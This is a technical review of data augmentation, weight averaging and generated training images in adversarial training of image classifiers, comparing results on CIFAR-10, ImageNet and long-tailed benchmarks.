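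The effect is clear with AutoAugment, which uses the same settings for every network. At the best checkpoint, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points on the WRN-34-1, but raised it by 0.9 on the ResNet-18 and by 2.3 on the WRN-34-10, which has 46 million weights. The last figure comes from Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same training settings.

The effect of augmentation also depends on the training loss. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 49.1% to 48.6%, while IDBH still raised it to 50.9%. TRADES already limits overfitting, so AutoAugment may have less of it to prevent while producing images that are just as hard.

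### Training on simple and complex augmentations together

Addepalli and colleagues conjecture that a complex augmentation such as AutoAugment helps only if the network has enough capacity and the benefit of the added variety outweighs the harm from the distance between augmented and test images. They expect attacks to increase that distance.

To check, they measured how far augmented images lie from unaltered ones in the features of a trained network. With crops and flips, the distance was 24.0 for unattacked images and 33.4 for attacked ones. With AutoAugment, it was 37.6 and 43.8. AutoAugment images were further away in both cases, but the attack increased the distance more for crops and flips. These figures support the general conjecture better than the claim that attacks make AutoAugment images especially distant.

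Their remedy, which trains on simple and complex versions of each image with separate batch-normalisation layers, raised clean accuracy more than robust accuracy on a ResNet-18. Trials with other complex augmentations had similar results. The table shows robust accuracy under the GAMA attack after training with the complex augmentation alone, and after training with two complex versions and one simple version of each image.

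| Augmentation | Alone | Two versions plus a simple one |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 50.00% | 51.09% |
| Cutout | 50.14% | 51.60% |
| Colour jitter | 48.82% | 51.62% |
| RandAugment | 44.66% | 51.33% |
| CutMix, improved code | 47.65% | 51.58% |
| MixUp | 45.07% | 50.01% |

The method makes augmentations useful even if they do badly alone, but none of them beats two extra random crops by more than about half a point. Without both the separate layers and the penalty on differing predictions, a ResNet-18 trained on one simple and three AutoAugment versions had only 4.2% robust accuracy.

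These results can't show the effect of augmentation alone, because the recipe also includes weight averaging, adversarial weight perturbation and an attack limit that grows from zero to 8/255 during training.

### A policy for each image

IDBH uses the same settings for every image and every stage of training. AROID, the method of Li and colleagues, instead trains a second network that looks at each image and outputs probabilities for the available operations and strengths. It rates an augmented image *x̂* by

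$$\big[\ell(f_\theta(\hat x+\delta),y)-\ell(f_\theta(\hat x),y)\big]-\lambda\big[\ell(g(\hat x),y)-\ell(g(x),y)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much an attack raises the loss of the network being trained, so it rewards augmentations that expose weaknesses. The second is how much the augmentation raises the loss of *g*, a fixed network trained on unaugmented images, so it penalises changes that make the picture hard to recognise. Suppose an attack raises the first network's loss by 0.8 and the augmentation raises *g*'s loss by 1.0. With λ = 0.4, the score is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4.

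Operations such as rotation or erasing give no usable gradient for the second network, so it learns by trial and error. For each image, it samples eight augmentations and becomes more likely to choose those that score above the average of the eight. Another term keeps any probability from becoming very large or very small. Without this term, the second network settled on a few operations and robust accuracy fell from 50.6% to 22.5%.

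On a WRN-34-10 without weight averaging, AROID reached 55.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.3% for IDBH and 52.3% for crops and flips. On a ResNet-18, its lead over IDBH was only 0.1 points (50.57% to 50.47%). Its clearer advantage over IDBH is speed, since learning the policy took about 9.5 hours instead of 412.

Two further trials suggest that tailoring the augmentation to each image matters less than the choice of operations. Reusing a policy from an earlier run lowered the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the ResNet-18, picking operations uniformly at random from the same set gave 49.2% robust accuracy, a point better than crops and flips, though clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

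### Changing the loss and the schedule too

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, combined IDBH with a different loss and learning-rate schedule. The loss asks for a fixed score *M* for the correct class and zero for all others:

$$k\,(z_y-M)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}z_j^2$$

Cross-entropy always falls as the score for the correct class rises, but this loss rises again once the score passes *M*, so training does not keep pushing the network to be more confident. The learning rate climbs from zero to 0.2 and then returns to zero. All the results below use this schedule and are for the last checkpoint of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

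| Loss | Augmentation | Weight averaging | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Crops and flips | No | 45.19% |
| Squared | Crops and flips | No | 48.59% |
| Cross-entropy | IDBH | No | 50.00% |
| Squared | IDBH | No | 51.54% |
| Squared | IDBH | Yes | 52.30% |

IDBH added 4.8 points with cross-entropy and 3.0 with the squared loss. These gains are large partly because the comparison uses last checkpoints, so they include the benefit of preventing overfitting that early stopping would also have avoided. An early-stopped network with cross-entropy, crops and flips, and the usual schedule reached 47.9%. The final 52.30% comes from changing the loss, augmentation and schedule and from adding weight averaging, which contributed 0.76 points.

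Liu suspected that random erasing was the most important part of these augmentation schemes. With cross-entropy and the usual schedule, adding it to crops and flips raised the last checkpoint's robust accuracy from 41.1% to 45.5% but slightly lowered the best checkpoint's, to 47.6%. Erasing alone thus gave the same pattern as in 2020, so the other layers of IDBH must matter too.

More recent work also favours combinations. *The Power of Many* (2025) reports that existing augmentations generally fail to give significant robustness alone, and proposes combining diverse ones. By then, Wei and colleagues had listed augmentation as one remedy for robust overfitting. Some newer papers use the term more broadly, to include adding new images as well as altering existing ones. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests augmentation with a million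 generated images.

### Is averaging necessary?

To separate the effects of augmentation and weight averaging, we need networks trained with neither method, with each alone, and with both. Each row of the table compares these four cases at the best checkpoint. The first five rows use plain PGD training and AutoAttack evaluation. The last row, from Rebuffi and colleagues, uses TRADES training and AA+MT evaluation, and its figure for CutMix alone is inferred from their pair experiment.

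| Network and augmentation | Neither | Averaging only | Augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Cutout | 48.21% | 49.18% | 49.18% | 50.18% |
| ResNet-18, CutMix | 48.21% | 49.18% | 49.73% | 50.57% |
| ResNet-18, strong IDBH | 48.21% | 49.18% | 50.74% | 51.49% |
| WRN-34-10, CutMix | 52.26% | 54.29% | 53.38% | 56.03% |
| WRN-34-10, AROID | 52.26% | 54.29% | 55.91% | 56.67% |
| WRN-28-10, CutMix | 53.66% | 54.44% | About 52.5% | 57.50% |

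Augmentation can help without weight averaging. In the first five rows, augmentation alone improves on early stopping, and IDBH and AROID alone do better than averaging alone. Combining augmentation with averaging adds another 0.8 to 2.7 points.

The two gains also mostly add up, or overlap a little, instead of depending on each other. On the ResNet-18, averaging adds about as much with crops and flips as with Cutout or CutMix. CutMix needs averaging to help only in the last row, so the large interaction that Rebuffi and colleagues found does not hold in general. Their loss, batch size and schedule all differed from those in the other rows, and nobody seems to have tested which difference caused it.

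Li and Spratling's trials weaken the idea that averaging helps most when augmentation keeps robust accuracy steady. TrivialAugment and AutoAugment kept it steadiest on the ResNet-18, yet averaging raised the best checkpoint of each by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for crops and flips. However, those checkpoints were selected using PGD and may not have been the best ones. At the last checkpoint, averaging added 0.8 points with TrivialAugment, 0.9 with AutoAugment and 0.5 with crops and flips, as the idea predicts, but it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with CutMix.

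Adversarial weight perturbation can largely replace weight averaging. With weak IDBH and weight perturbation, the ResNet-18 reached 52.27% robust accuracy, and adding averaging raised this by only 0.19 points. Averaging added 0.28 points on the WRN-34-10, and only 0.05 with AROID on the same kind of network. Weight perturbation also nearly eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy on the WRN-34-10. With IDBH and averaging, robust accuracy fell from 57.7% to 54.1% by the end of training, whereas with IDBH and weight perturbation it fell only from 57.9% to 57.7%.

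## Do the gains hold for transformers, larger images and today's training recipes?

Almost all the results so far come from convolutional networks and 32×32 images. On ImageNet, where input images are usually 224×224 pixels, the evidence conflicts. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that strong augmentation lowered robust accuracy by nine points, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a gain of about five points on one type of network from much the same methods. The main reason for the difference seems to be that Singh and colleagues started from networks that had already had ordinary training.

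Much of this work concerns vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, and combines information from all of them in every layer. Unlike a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels by design, it has to learn which parts of an image belong together. It therefore needs a lot of augmentation in ordinary training, and the usual recipe uses MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing together.

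### Starting from random weights

Debenedetti and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four methods on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million weights, and used random crops, flips and slight colour changes in every run. The table shows robust accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks at ε = 4/255, the usual perturbation limit for ImageNet.

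| Added to crops, flips and colour changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| Random Erasing | 67.28% | 39.22% |
| MixUp | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| RandAugment | 65.34% | 37.64% |
| CutMix | 61.62% | 36.30% |
| All four | 55.96% | 35.38% |
| CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing | 55.64% | 32.40% |

No combination of methods produced a more robust network than light augmentation alone. Since every combination is available, we can average each method's effect over the eight pairs of networks that differ only in that method. CutMix and RandAugment each lowered robustness by 2.3 points and Random Erasing lowered it by 0.5, but MixUp raised it by 0.6. MixUp's gain comes entirely from the runs with CutMix, where it raised robustness by 2.4 points. Without CutMix, it lowered robustness by 1.1 points. This is probably because the training library normally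 applies only one of the two methods to each batch, so adding MixUp means using less CutMix. CutMix was the worst single method here, although Rebuffi and colleagues had found it to be the best on CIFAR-10.

A larger network lost even more than the one with 3 million weights, so small size alone probably doesn't explain the loss. On the full ImageNet, XCiT-S12, with 26 million weights, reached only 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual transformer recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues then made three changes in turn. Raising the attack limit gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points, dropping the four strong augmentations added 9.4, and making the penalty on large weights (weight decay) ten times stronger added 3.0, which brought accuracy to 41.78%.

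Clean accuracy hardly moved during these changes, staying between 71.7% and 72.3%. If strong augmentation had merely overloaded the network, clean accuracy should have suffered too. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the training attack was too weak instead. To save computation, they trained against a one-step attack, and they measured how far an attack of *k* steps falls short of one with 200 steps:

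$$d_k=\frac{\ell(x+\delta_k)-\ell(x+\delta_{200})}{\ell(x+\delta_{200})}$$

If one step raises the loss to 1.5 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then *d* is −0.25. The one-step attack fell much further short of the 200-step attack on the XCiT-S12 trained with strong augmentation than on the one trained with the light recipe. The strongly augmented network was therefore trained on attacks much weaker than those in the test. But the two networks also differed in weight decay, so augmentation may not be the only cause.

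The light recipe also did better on other architectures. It raised robust accuracy from 32.7% to 37.9% on DeiT-S, a standard small transformer, and from 34.1% to 34.7% on PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with simple averaging. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with some design features taken from transformers, failed to train with strong augmentation but reached 44.4% with the light recipe. These comparisons change several parts of the recipe at once, so we can't tell from them how much of each gain comes from augmentation.

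### Pre-trained transformers on small datasets

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) took transformers pretrained to classify unattacked ImageNet images and trained them adversarially for 40 epochs at ε = 8/255, with ten-step PGD. CutMix, MixUp and the two together all raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million weights, on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment lowered it. The pattern was similar for Swin-B, a transformer that processes images at several scales, on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

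They did not average the weights, and concluded that transformers, unlike convolutional networks, benefit from augmentation directly. Li and Spratling showed that convolutional networks can too. The evidence for transformers is also limited to curves under 20-step PGD, which can overestimate the robustness of networks trained with mixed labels.

Mo and colleagues report networks trained with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule both before and after they made CutMix and MixUp their default, so we can make a rough check with AutoAttack.

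| Network and dataset | Clean: crops and flips → with CutMix and MixUp | Robust: crops and flips → with CutMix and MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.53% → 83.16% | 48.33% → 49.06% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 83.75% → 83.36% | 45.28% → 46.89% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 91.40% → 93.40% | 64.20% → 67.00% |
| Swin-B, Imagenette | 95.60% → 96.40% | 74.00% → 74.60% |

All four networks became more robust, but only modestly. The Imagenette results are especially uncertain because that test set has only 500 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about two points.

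Pre-training mattered far more than augmentation, raising robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Without it, ViT-B classified only about 30% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, a fit so poor that augmentation had little overfitting to prevent.

### Heavy augmentation after ordinary training

Singh and colleagues first trained each network on ImageNet in the ordinary way, then trained it adversarially on the same images, so pre-training added no new data. They used a two-step attack at ε = 4/255 and trained for 50 epochs unless stated otherwise. Their heavy augmentation combined RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp and Random Erasing.

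They tested ConvNeXt-T, the transformer ViT-S, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, a hybrid that cuts the image into patches but processes them with convolutions. They also tested a version of each with a "convolutional stem", a few small convolutions that replace the initial cut into patches. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Random start, crops only | Pre-trained, crops only | Pre-trained, heavy | Pre-trained, heavy, 300 epochs |
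|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Heavy augmentation added about five points on ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing on the other networks. The same step also introduced label smoothing and weight averaging, which probably contributed little. Varying the amount of label smoothing changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect from averaging.

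Training for 300 epochs added about two points on ConvNeXt-T and between 3.8 and 5.7 on the others. Singh and colleagues conclude that transformer-like networks need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. That is plausible, but they did not train any network for 300 epochs with crops alone, so the extra time might have helped even without heavy augmentation. Mo and colleagues provide some indirect support for the conclusion, since they found no benefit from doubling their training to 80 epochs, apparently with only crops and flips.

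Heavy augmentation could also change robustness to attacks that the networks had not trained against. It raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 42.4% to 47.8% when the network had a convolutional stem, but lowered it from 42.4% to 38.1% when the network did not.

### Why the ImageNet results differ

The best evidence that pre-training matters comes from ConvNeXt. Both teams failed to train it with heavy augmentation from random weights, but the same kind of augmentation made it more robust when it had first been pre-trained with ordinary training. For small transformers, heavy augmentation seems to reduce robustness without pre-training and to have roughly no effect with it. A pre-trained network can already recognise most objects, so it doesn't have to learn this from images that are both augmented and adversarially perturbed.

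Attack strength explains less. When Singh and colleagues replaced their two-step attack with a one-step attack, the ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem and heavy augmentation reached 46.4%, only 1.1 points less. One-step training can therefore work with heavy augmentation if the network starts from good weights. Weak attacks may still have harmed the XCiT runs, which started from random weights.

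The two teams also used different baselines. Debenedetti and colleagues counted crops, flips and colour changes as light augmentation, whereas the baseline of Singh and colleagues had only crops. On the ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, robust accuracy was 42.2% with crops, 45.3% with crops, flips and colour changes, and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. Flips and colour changes, which Debenedetti and colleagues already had in their baseline, therefore account for 3.1 points of the apparent 5.3-point gain, and the heavier methods for the other 2.2. On the ViT-S with a convolutional stem, robust accuracy was 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0% respectively, differences too small to rank the three settings on 5,000 test images.

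The recipes also differ in weight decay. Debenedetti and colleagues got their best results with a weight decay of 0.5 and light augmentation. Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation and found that raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5% on ConvNeXt-T and from 44.0% to 37.2% on ViT-S, both with convolutional stems. Heavy augmentation and high weight decay together evidently regularised the models too much. An augmentation that fails in one recipe may therefore work in another with less regularisation.

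The role of network size is harder to judge. Both teams also trained larger networks, but each used only its own preferred augmentation.

### Does averaging matter on ImageNet?

Singh and colleagues say that averaging had little or no effect, but they don't report accuracies for an unaveraged network. Their paper also gives two different decay rates, 0.999 and 0.9999. With their batches of 1,392 images, an epoch has about 920 steps, so the average spans about 1.1 epochs at the first rate and 11 at the second.

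Their learning-rate schedule may explain why averaging did so little. The rate falls along a cosine curve, so the weights move less and less towards the end of training, and a short average combines nearly identical networks. Rebuffi and colleagues kept the rate constant for the last third of training, and the ImageNet result doesn't rule out that averaging would help with a schedule like that. Neither Debenedetti and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues list averaging in their recipes.

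### Rare classes

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have about the same number of images in each class, but many real datasets have a few common classes and many rare ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) studied augmentation on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest. If the largest class keeps its 5,000 images, the smallest has 100.

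To stop the network from favouring common classes, they used a loss that takes the number of images in each class, *n*, into account:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

Here *z* is the network's score for a class and *y* is the correct class. During training, this gives a class with 5,000 images an advantage of log 50 ≈ 3.9 over a class with 100. The network has to learn higher scores for the rare class to compensate, and the advantage disappears at test time.

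Robust overfitting occurred here too. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.78% at the best checkpoint to 26.97% at the last. With RandAugment, it was 34.24% at the best checkpoint and 33.44% at the last. RandAugment also raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 68.9% to 70.9%. The other six augmentations tested, including Cutout, MixUp and CutMix, raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On a WRN-34-10, AutoAugment raised it from 32.80% to 37.15%.

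Yue and colleagues contrast these gains with earlier findings that augmentation alone did not improve robustness on balanced data. The contrast is smaller than it looks, since Li and Spratling had already obtained gains from augmentation alone on the ordinary CIFAR-10. In Yue and colleagues' tests, PGD again overestimated the benefit of mixing images. MixUp gained 2.8 points under PGD but only 1.1 under AutoAttack, whereas Cutout gained about 1.5 under both.

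If augmentation makes up for a shortage of images, it should help more as the rare classes shrink. RandAugment added 1.4 points when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, 1.0 at 20 times, 2.5 at 50 times and 2.0 at 100 times. The gains are larger at the two higher ratios, but they don't rise steadily. The largest gain is also at the ratio for which Yue and colleagues seem to have tuned RandAugment's strength.

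They attribute RandAugment's success to its diversity. When they restricted it to one of its 14 operations at a time, only the contrast operation improved robustness. Solarize, Equalize and AutoContrast, which stretches an image's brightness range, were clearly harmful. Yet adding those three to the other 11 improved the result.

| Operations available to RandAugment | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
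| 11, without the three harmful ones | 32.12% |
| 11 and AutoContrast | 32.51% |
| 11 and Equalize | 32.59% |
| 11 and Solarize | 32.76% |
| 11, Solarize and Equalize | 33.49% |
| All 14 | 34.24% |

In another test, they randomly chose sets of 2 to 14 operations, five sets of each size, and robust accuracy rose with the size of the set. This agrees with Li and Spratling's finding that a wider choice of operations reduces overfitting.

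The trials of single operations are weaker evidence that diversity helps. When Solarize is the only operation, RandAugment applies it to every training image, so the network may rarely see a normal photograph. That could do harm even if diversity didn't matter. With 14 operations, Solarize affects only some of the images, and another option leaves the image unchanged. The benefit from adding Solarize also conflicts with the results of Rebuffi and colleagues, who gained a point by removing it along with Invert and Posterize. However, the RandAugment used by Yue and colleagues didn't include Invert, by far the most harmful operation in the earlier tests.

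### Augmentation inside the loss

Some recent methods use augmentation to define part of the training loss, as Tack and colleagues did in 2021. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, make two augmented versions of each image, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and attack both. They then blend the attacked versions and penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions:

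$$f\big(\lambda(x_1+\delta_1)+(1-\lambda)(x_2+\delta_2)\big)\;\approx\;\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

This resembles MixUp, but both versions come from the same photograph, so the method doesn't need to mix labels from different classes. This penalty lets the prediction change gradually as the image changes, as long as the predicted class stays the same, whereas the earlier one encouraged identical predictions.

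Wang and colleagues also weaken the attack on images near the decision boundary. They identify these as correctly classified images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 can make the network misclassify. In their trials on a ResNet-18, this hardly affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, but weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 newer ones. The comparisons used convolutional networks and images of at most 64×64 pixels. The full method also changes the loss and the attack, so its lead over other methods doesn't measure the benefit of augmentation alone.

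## Is robust accuracy limited by the amount of data?

A shortage of training images limits robust accuracy, but a shortage of photographs is only part of the reason, because generated images also help a great deal. Between 2020 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside images rose from 57% to almost 71%, largely because researchers trained generative models on the original 50,000 photographs and used them to make millions more images.

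### A proof for two artificial classes

The claim that robustness needs more data comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied an artificial problem with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, in which every "image" is a list of *d* numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is the centre of the first class and −θ the centre of the second, *z* is random Gaussian noise, and σ sets how noisy the images are. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a small constant times *d*^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to classify new, unaltered examples with an error of at most 1%. If an attacker may change every number by up to ε, and σ is at the top of its range, the number of examples needed, *n*, lies between two limits:

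$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The constants *c* and *c*′ do not depend on *d* or ε. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no method does much better than guessing under attack. With as many as the upper limit, simply averaging the examples gives a robust error of at most 1%. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of examples needed doubles when the images have four times as many numbers, and quadruples when ε doubles.

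A calculation shows why one training example can be enough to classify ordinary images but too few to withstand an attack. Suppose each image has 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, with class centres of +1 or −1 in every position and noise with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier multiplies each number in a new image by the corresponding number in one training example and adds up the products. The total favours the correct class by about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 550, so mistakes are rare. But the training example's numbers, which act as weights, are mostly noise and have an average size of 2.5. An attacker who shifts every number in the new image by 0.5 can therefore lower the total by 0.5 × 2.5 × 3,072 = 3,840 and reverse the decision. Averaging nine training examples cancels much of the noise and shrinks the average weight to about 1.2, so the same attack lowers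 the total by only about 1,800.

The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. With only a few examples, the best estimate of θ has small entries. If none of them exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every image of the first class and add it to every image of the second. A learner that has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart.

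Schmidt and colleagues also found a problem in which prior knowledge replaces the extra examples. In this version, every number is +1 or −1, and each matches its class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier still needs many more examples to withstand attacks. But rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Applying the same idea to MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

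To get evidence from real images, they trained networks on subsets of three datasets. It always took more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The theorem can't be used to calculate how many images would be enough, because photographs don't follow its Gaussian model. Data may not be the only limit, either. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present this result alongside theory which implies that a robust classifier also needs many parameters.

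### What extra photographs do

Most experiments with external data take their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs. To select images, Gowal and colleagues delete copies of CIFAR-10 test images, score the remaining photographs with an ordinary classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each class. They use the classifier's prediction as the label, which is called a pseudo-label because no person has checked it.

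Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images, and its best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping on CIFAR-10 alone. No other remedy in their study clearly beat early stopping. The extra images did not help without early stopping. The error over the last five epochs averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which they attribute to unstable training rather than overfitting. The test set's sampling error is only about half a point, so the swings reflect real differences between checkpoints, and choosing a good one improves robust accuracy.

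Rebuffi and colleagues found that 500,000 extra images completely removed robust overfitting on a WRN-28-10. In the preprint, they also test CutMix with and without these images. The table shows robust accuracy under AA+MT, and all the networks in it have averaged weights.

| Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Extra images, pad-and-crop | Extra images, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 63.05% | 62.06% |
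| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

On the smaller network, the extra images add 8.61 points, and CutMix adds 3.06 without any new images, about a third as much. The ratio is about the same on the larger network.

CutMix lowers the WRN-28-10's accuracy by a point when the extra images are present. If CutMix and extra images solved separate problems, their gains would add up, and the network would reach about 66% with both. Much of CutMix's benefit therefore seems to come from making up for missing images. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the loss to the network being too small to make use of both the extra photographs and the altered versions. CutMix still helps the larger WRN-70-16, which fits this explanation, but the gain of 0.68 points is small enough to be chance.

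### Number, variety, capacity or training?

"Limited by data" can mean that there are too few images or that the images are too similar. The network or the training procedure can also limit robust accuracy. A different change should help in each case.

| Possible limit | What should raise robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of images | More images of the same kind |
| Variety of images | The same number of images, but more varied ones |
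| Network capacity | A larger network trained on the same images |
| Training procedure | Longer training or a different method, with the same images and network |

Gowal and colleagues found that adding more photographs to the training data of a WRN-28-10 helped only up to a point. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The last two figures differ by less than the usual variation between runs, so going from 500,000 images to a million made no measurable difference.

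They suggest that the added photographs became less relevant. Each larger set reaches further down the classifier's ranking and so contains more images that may not show any CIFAR-10 class. The selection matters, because another set of 500,000 images, chosen with a different classifier, gave only 58.41%. But training time could also explain the result. Training used each original photograph about 200 times and each of the million extra ones only about ten times. The network was also the smallest in their study.

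Variety is harder to measure. Rebuffi and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test finds the closest visual match to each image, and they applied it to external photographs and generated images as well as augmented ones. Ideally, new images should resemble test images as often as they resemble training images. The table also shows the gain in robust accuracy from each source on a WRN-28-10. VDVAE, BigGAN and DDPM are generative models that each learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images and then generated a million new ones.

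| Source | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to its own kind | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 0.9–1.2 |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 3.06 |
| VDVAE | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 1.55 |
| DDPM | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% | 6.29 |
| External photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% | 8.61 |

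The three generators supplied equal numbers of images, yet the largest gain is almost six times the smallest, so the gain must depend on more than the number of images. The test also suggests that CutMix helps much less than external photographs because most CutMix images remain close to an image already in the training set.

The test predicts robustness only roughly, though. BigGAN's images are spread almost evenly between training and test images, but they help half as much as CutMix does. Most of them are closest to one another, so they are either unlike real photographs or too similar to each other. A CutMix image, by contrast, is made of pieces of real photographs. Closeness to the test set also doesn't show whether an image has the right label.

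### Images from a generator

DDPM is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Of the three generators, only DDPM produced images that prevented robust overfitting. Training on its million images alone gave a more robust network than training on the 50,000 real photographs alone, and mixing the two gave the best result. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which grew out of the same preprint, attributes the improvement to the greater diversity of generated images.

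A better generator raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training recipe but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. It also varied the number of generated images while fixing training at 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. The figures below are for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack.

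| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 200,000 generated images, robust accuracy barely declines late in training. Using 500,000 still improves the best checkpoint by nearly three more points, so the extra images do more than prevent robust overfitting.

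Beyond 500,000 generated images the gains are small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. With 50 million generated images, part of the reason is that the network never trains on most of them. It processes 20 million images over 400 epochs, and at most 16 million of those are generated. But this can't explain why going from 1 million to 5 million added only 0.7 points.

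Longer training helped a lot when generated images were plentiful. With 20 million of them and larger batches, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered it from 54.6% to 53.1%. A larger network also helped. With a million generated images and the same settings, a WRN-70-16 reached 65.5%, about two points more than the smaller WRN-28-10. Training the larger network on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs gave 70.69%, four points above the best earlier network trained with real external photographs.

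For a fixed number of generated images, their quality had a large effect on robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. A million images made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy, which was still better than using no generated images. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.5 and raised robust accuracy to 62.8%, and twenty steps gave 1.8 and 63.4%.

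### Augmentation when images are plentiful

If augmentation makes up for a shortage of training images, it should stop helping once a generator supplies enough of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on a WRN-28-10, using weight averaging and a million EDM-generated images.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
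| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

None of the stronger augmentations helped. AutoAugment and CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point, which is probably a real loss because the standard deviation over five runs with pad-and-crop was only 0.12 points. Cutout and IDBH made no clear difference, although IDBH had worked well on CIFAR-10 alone.

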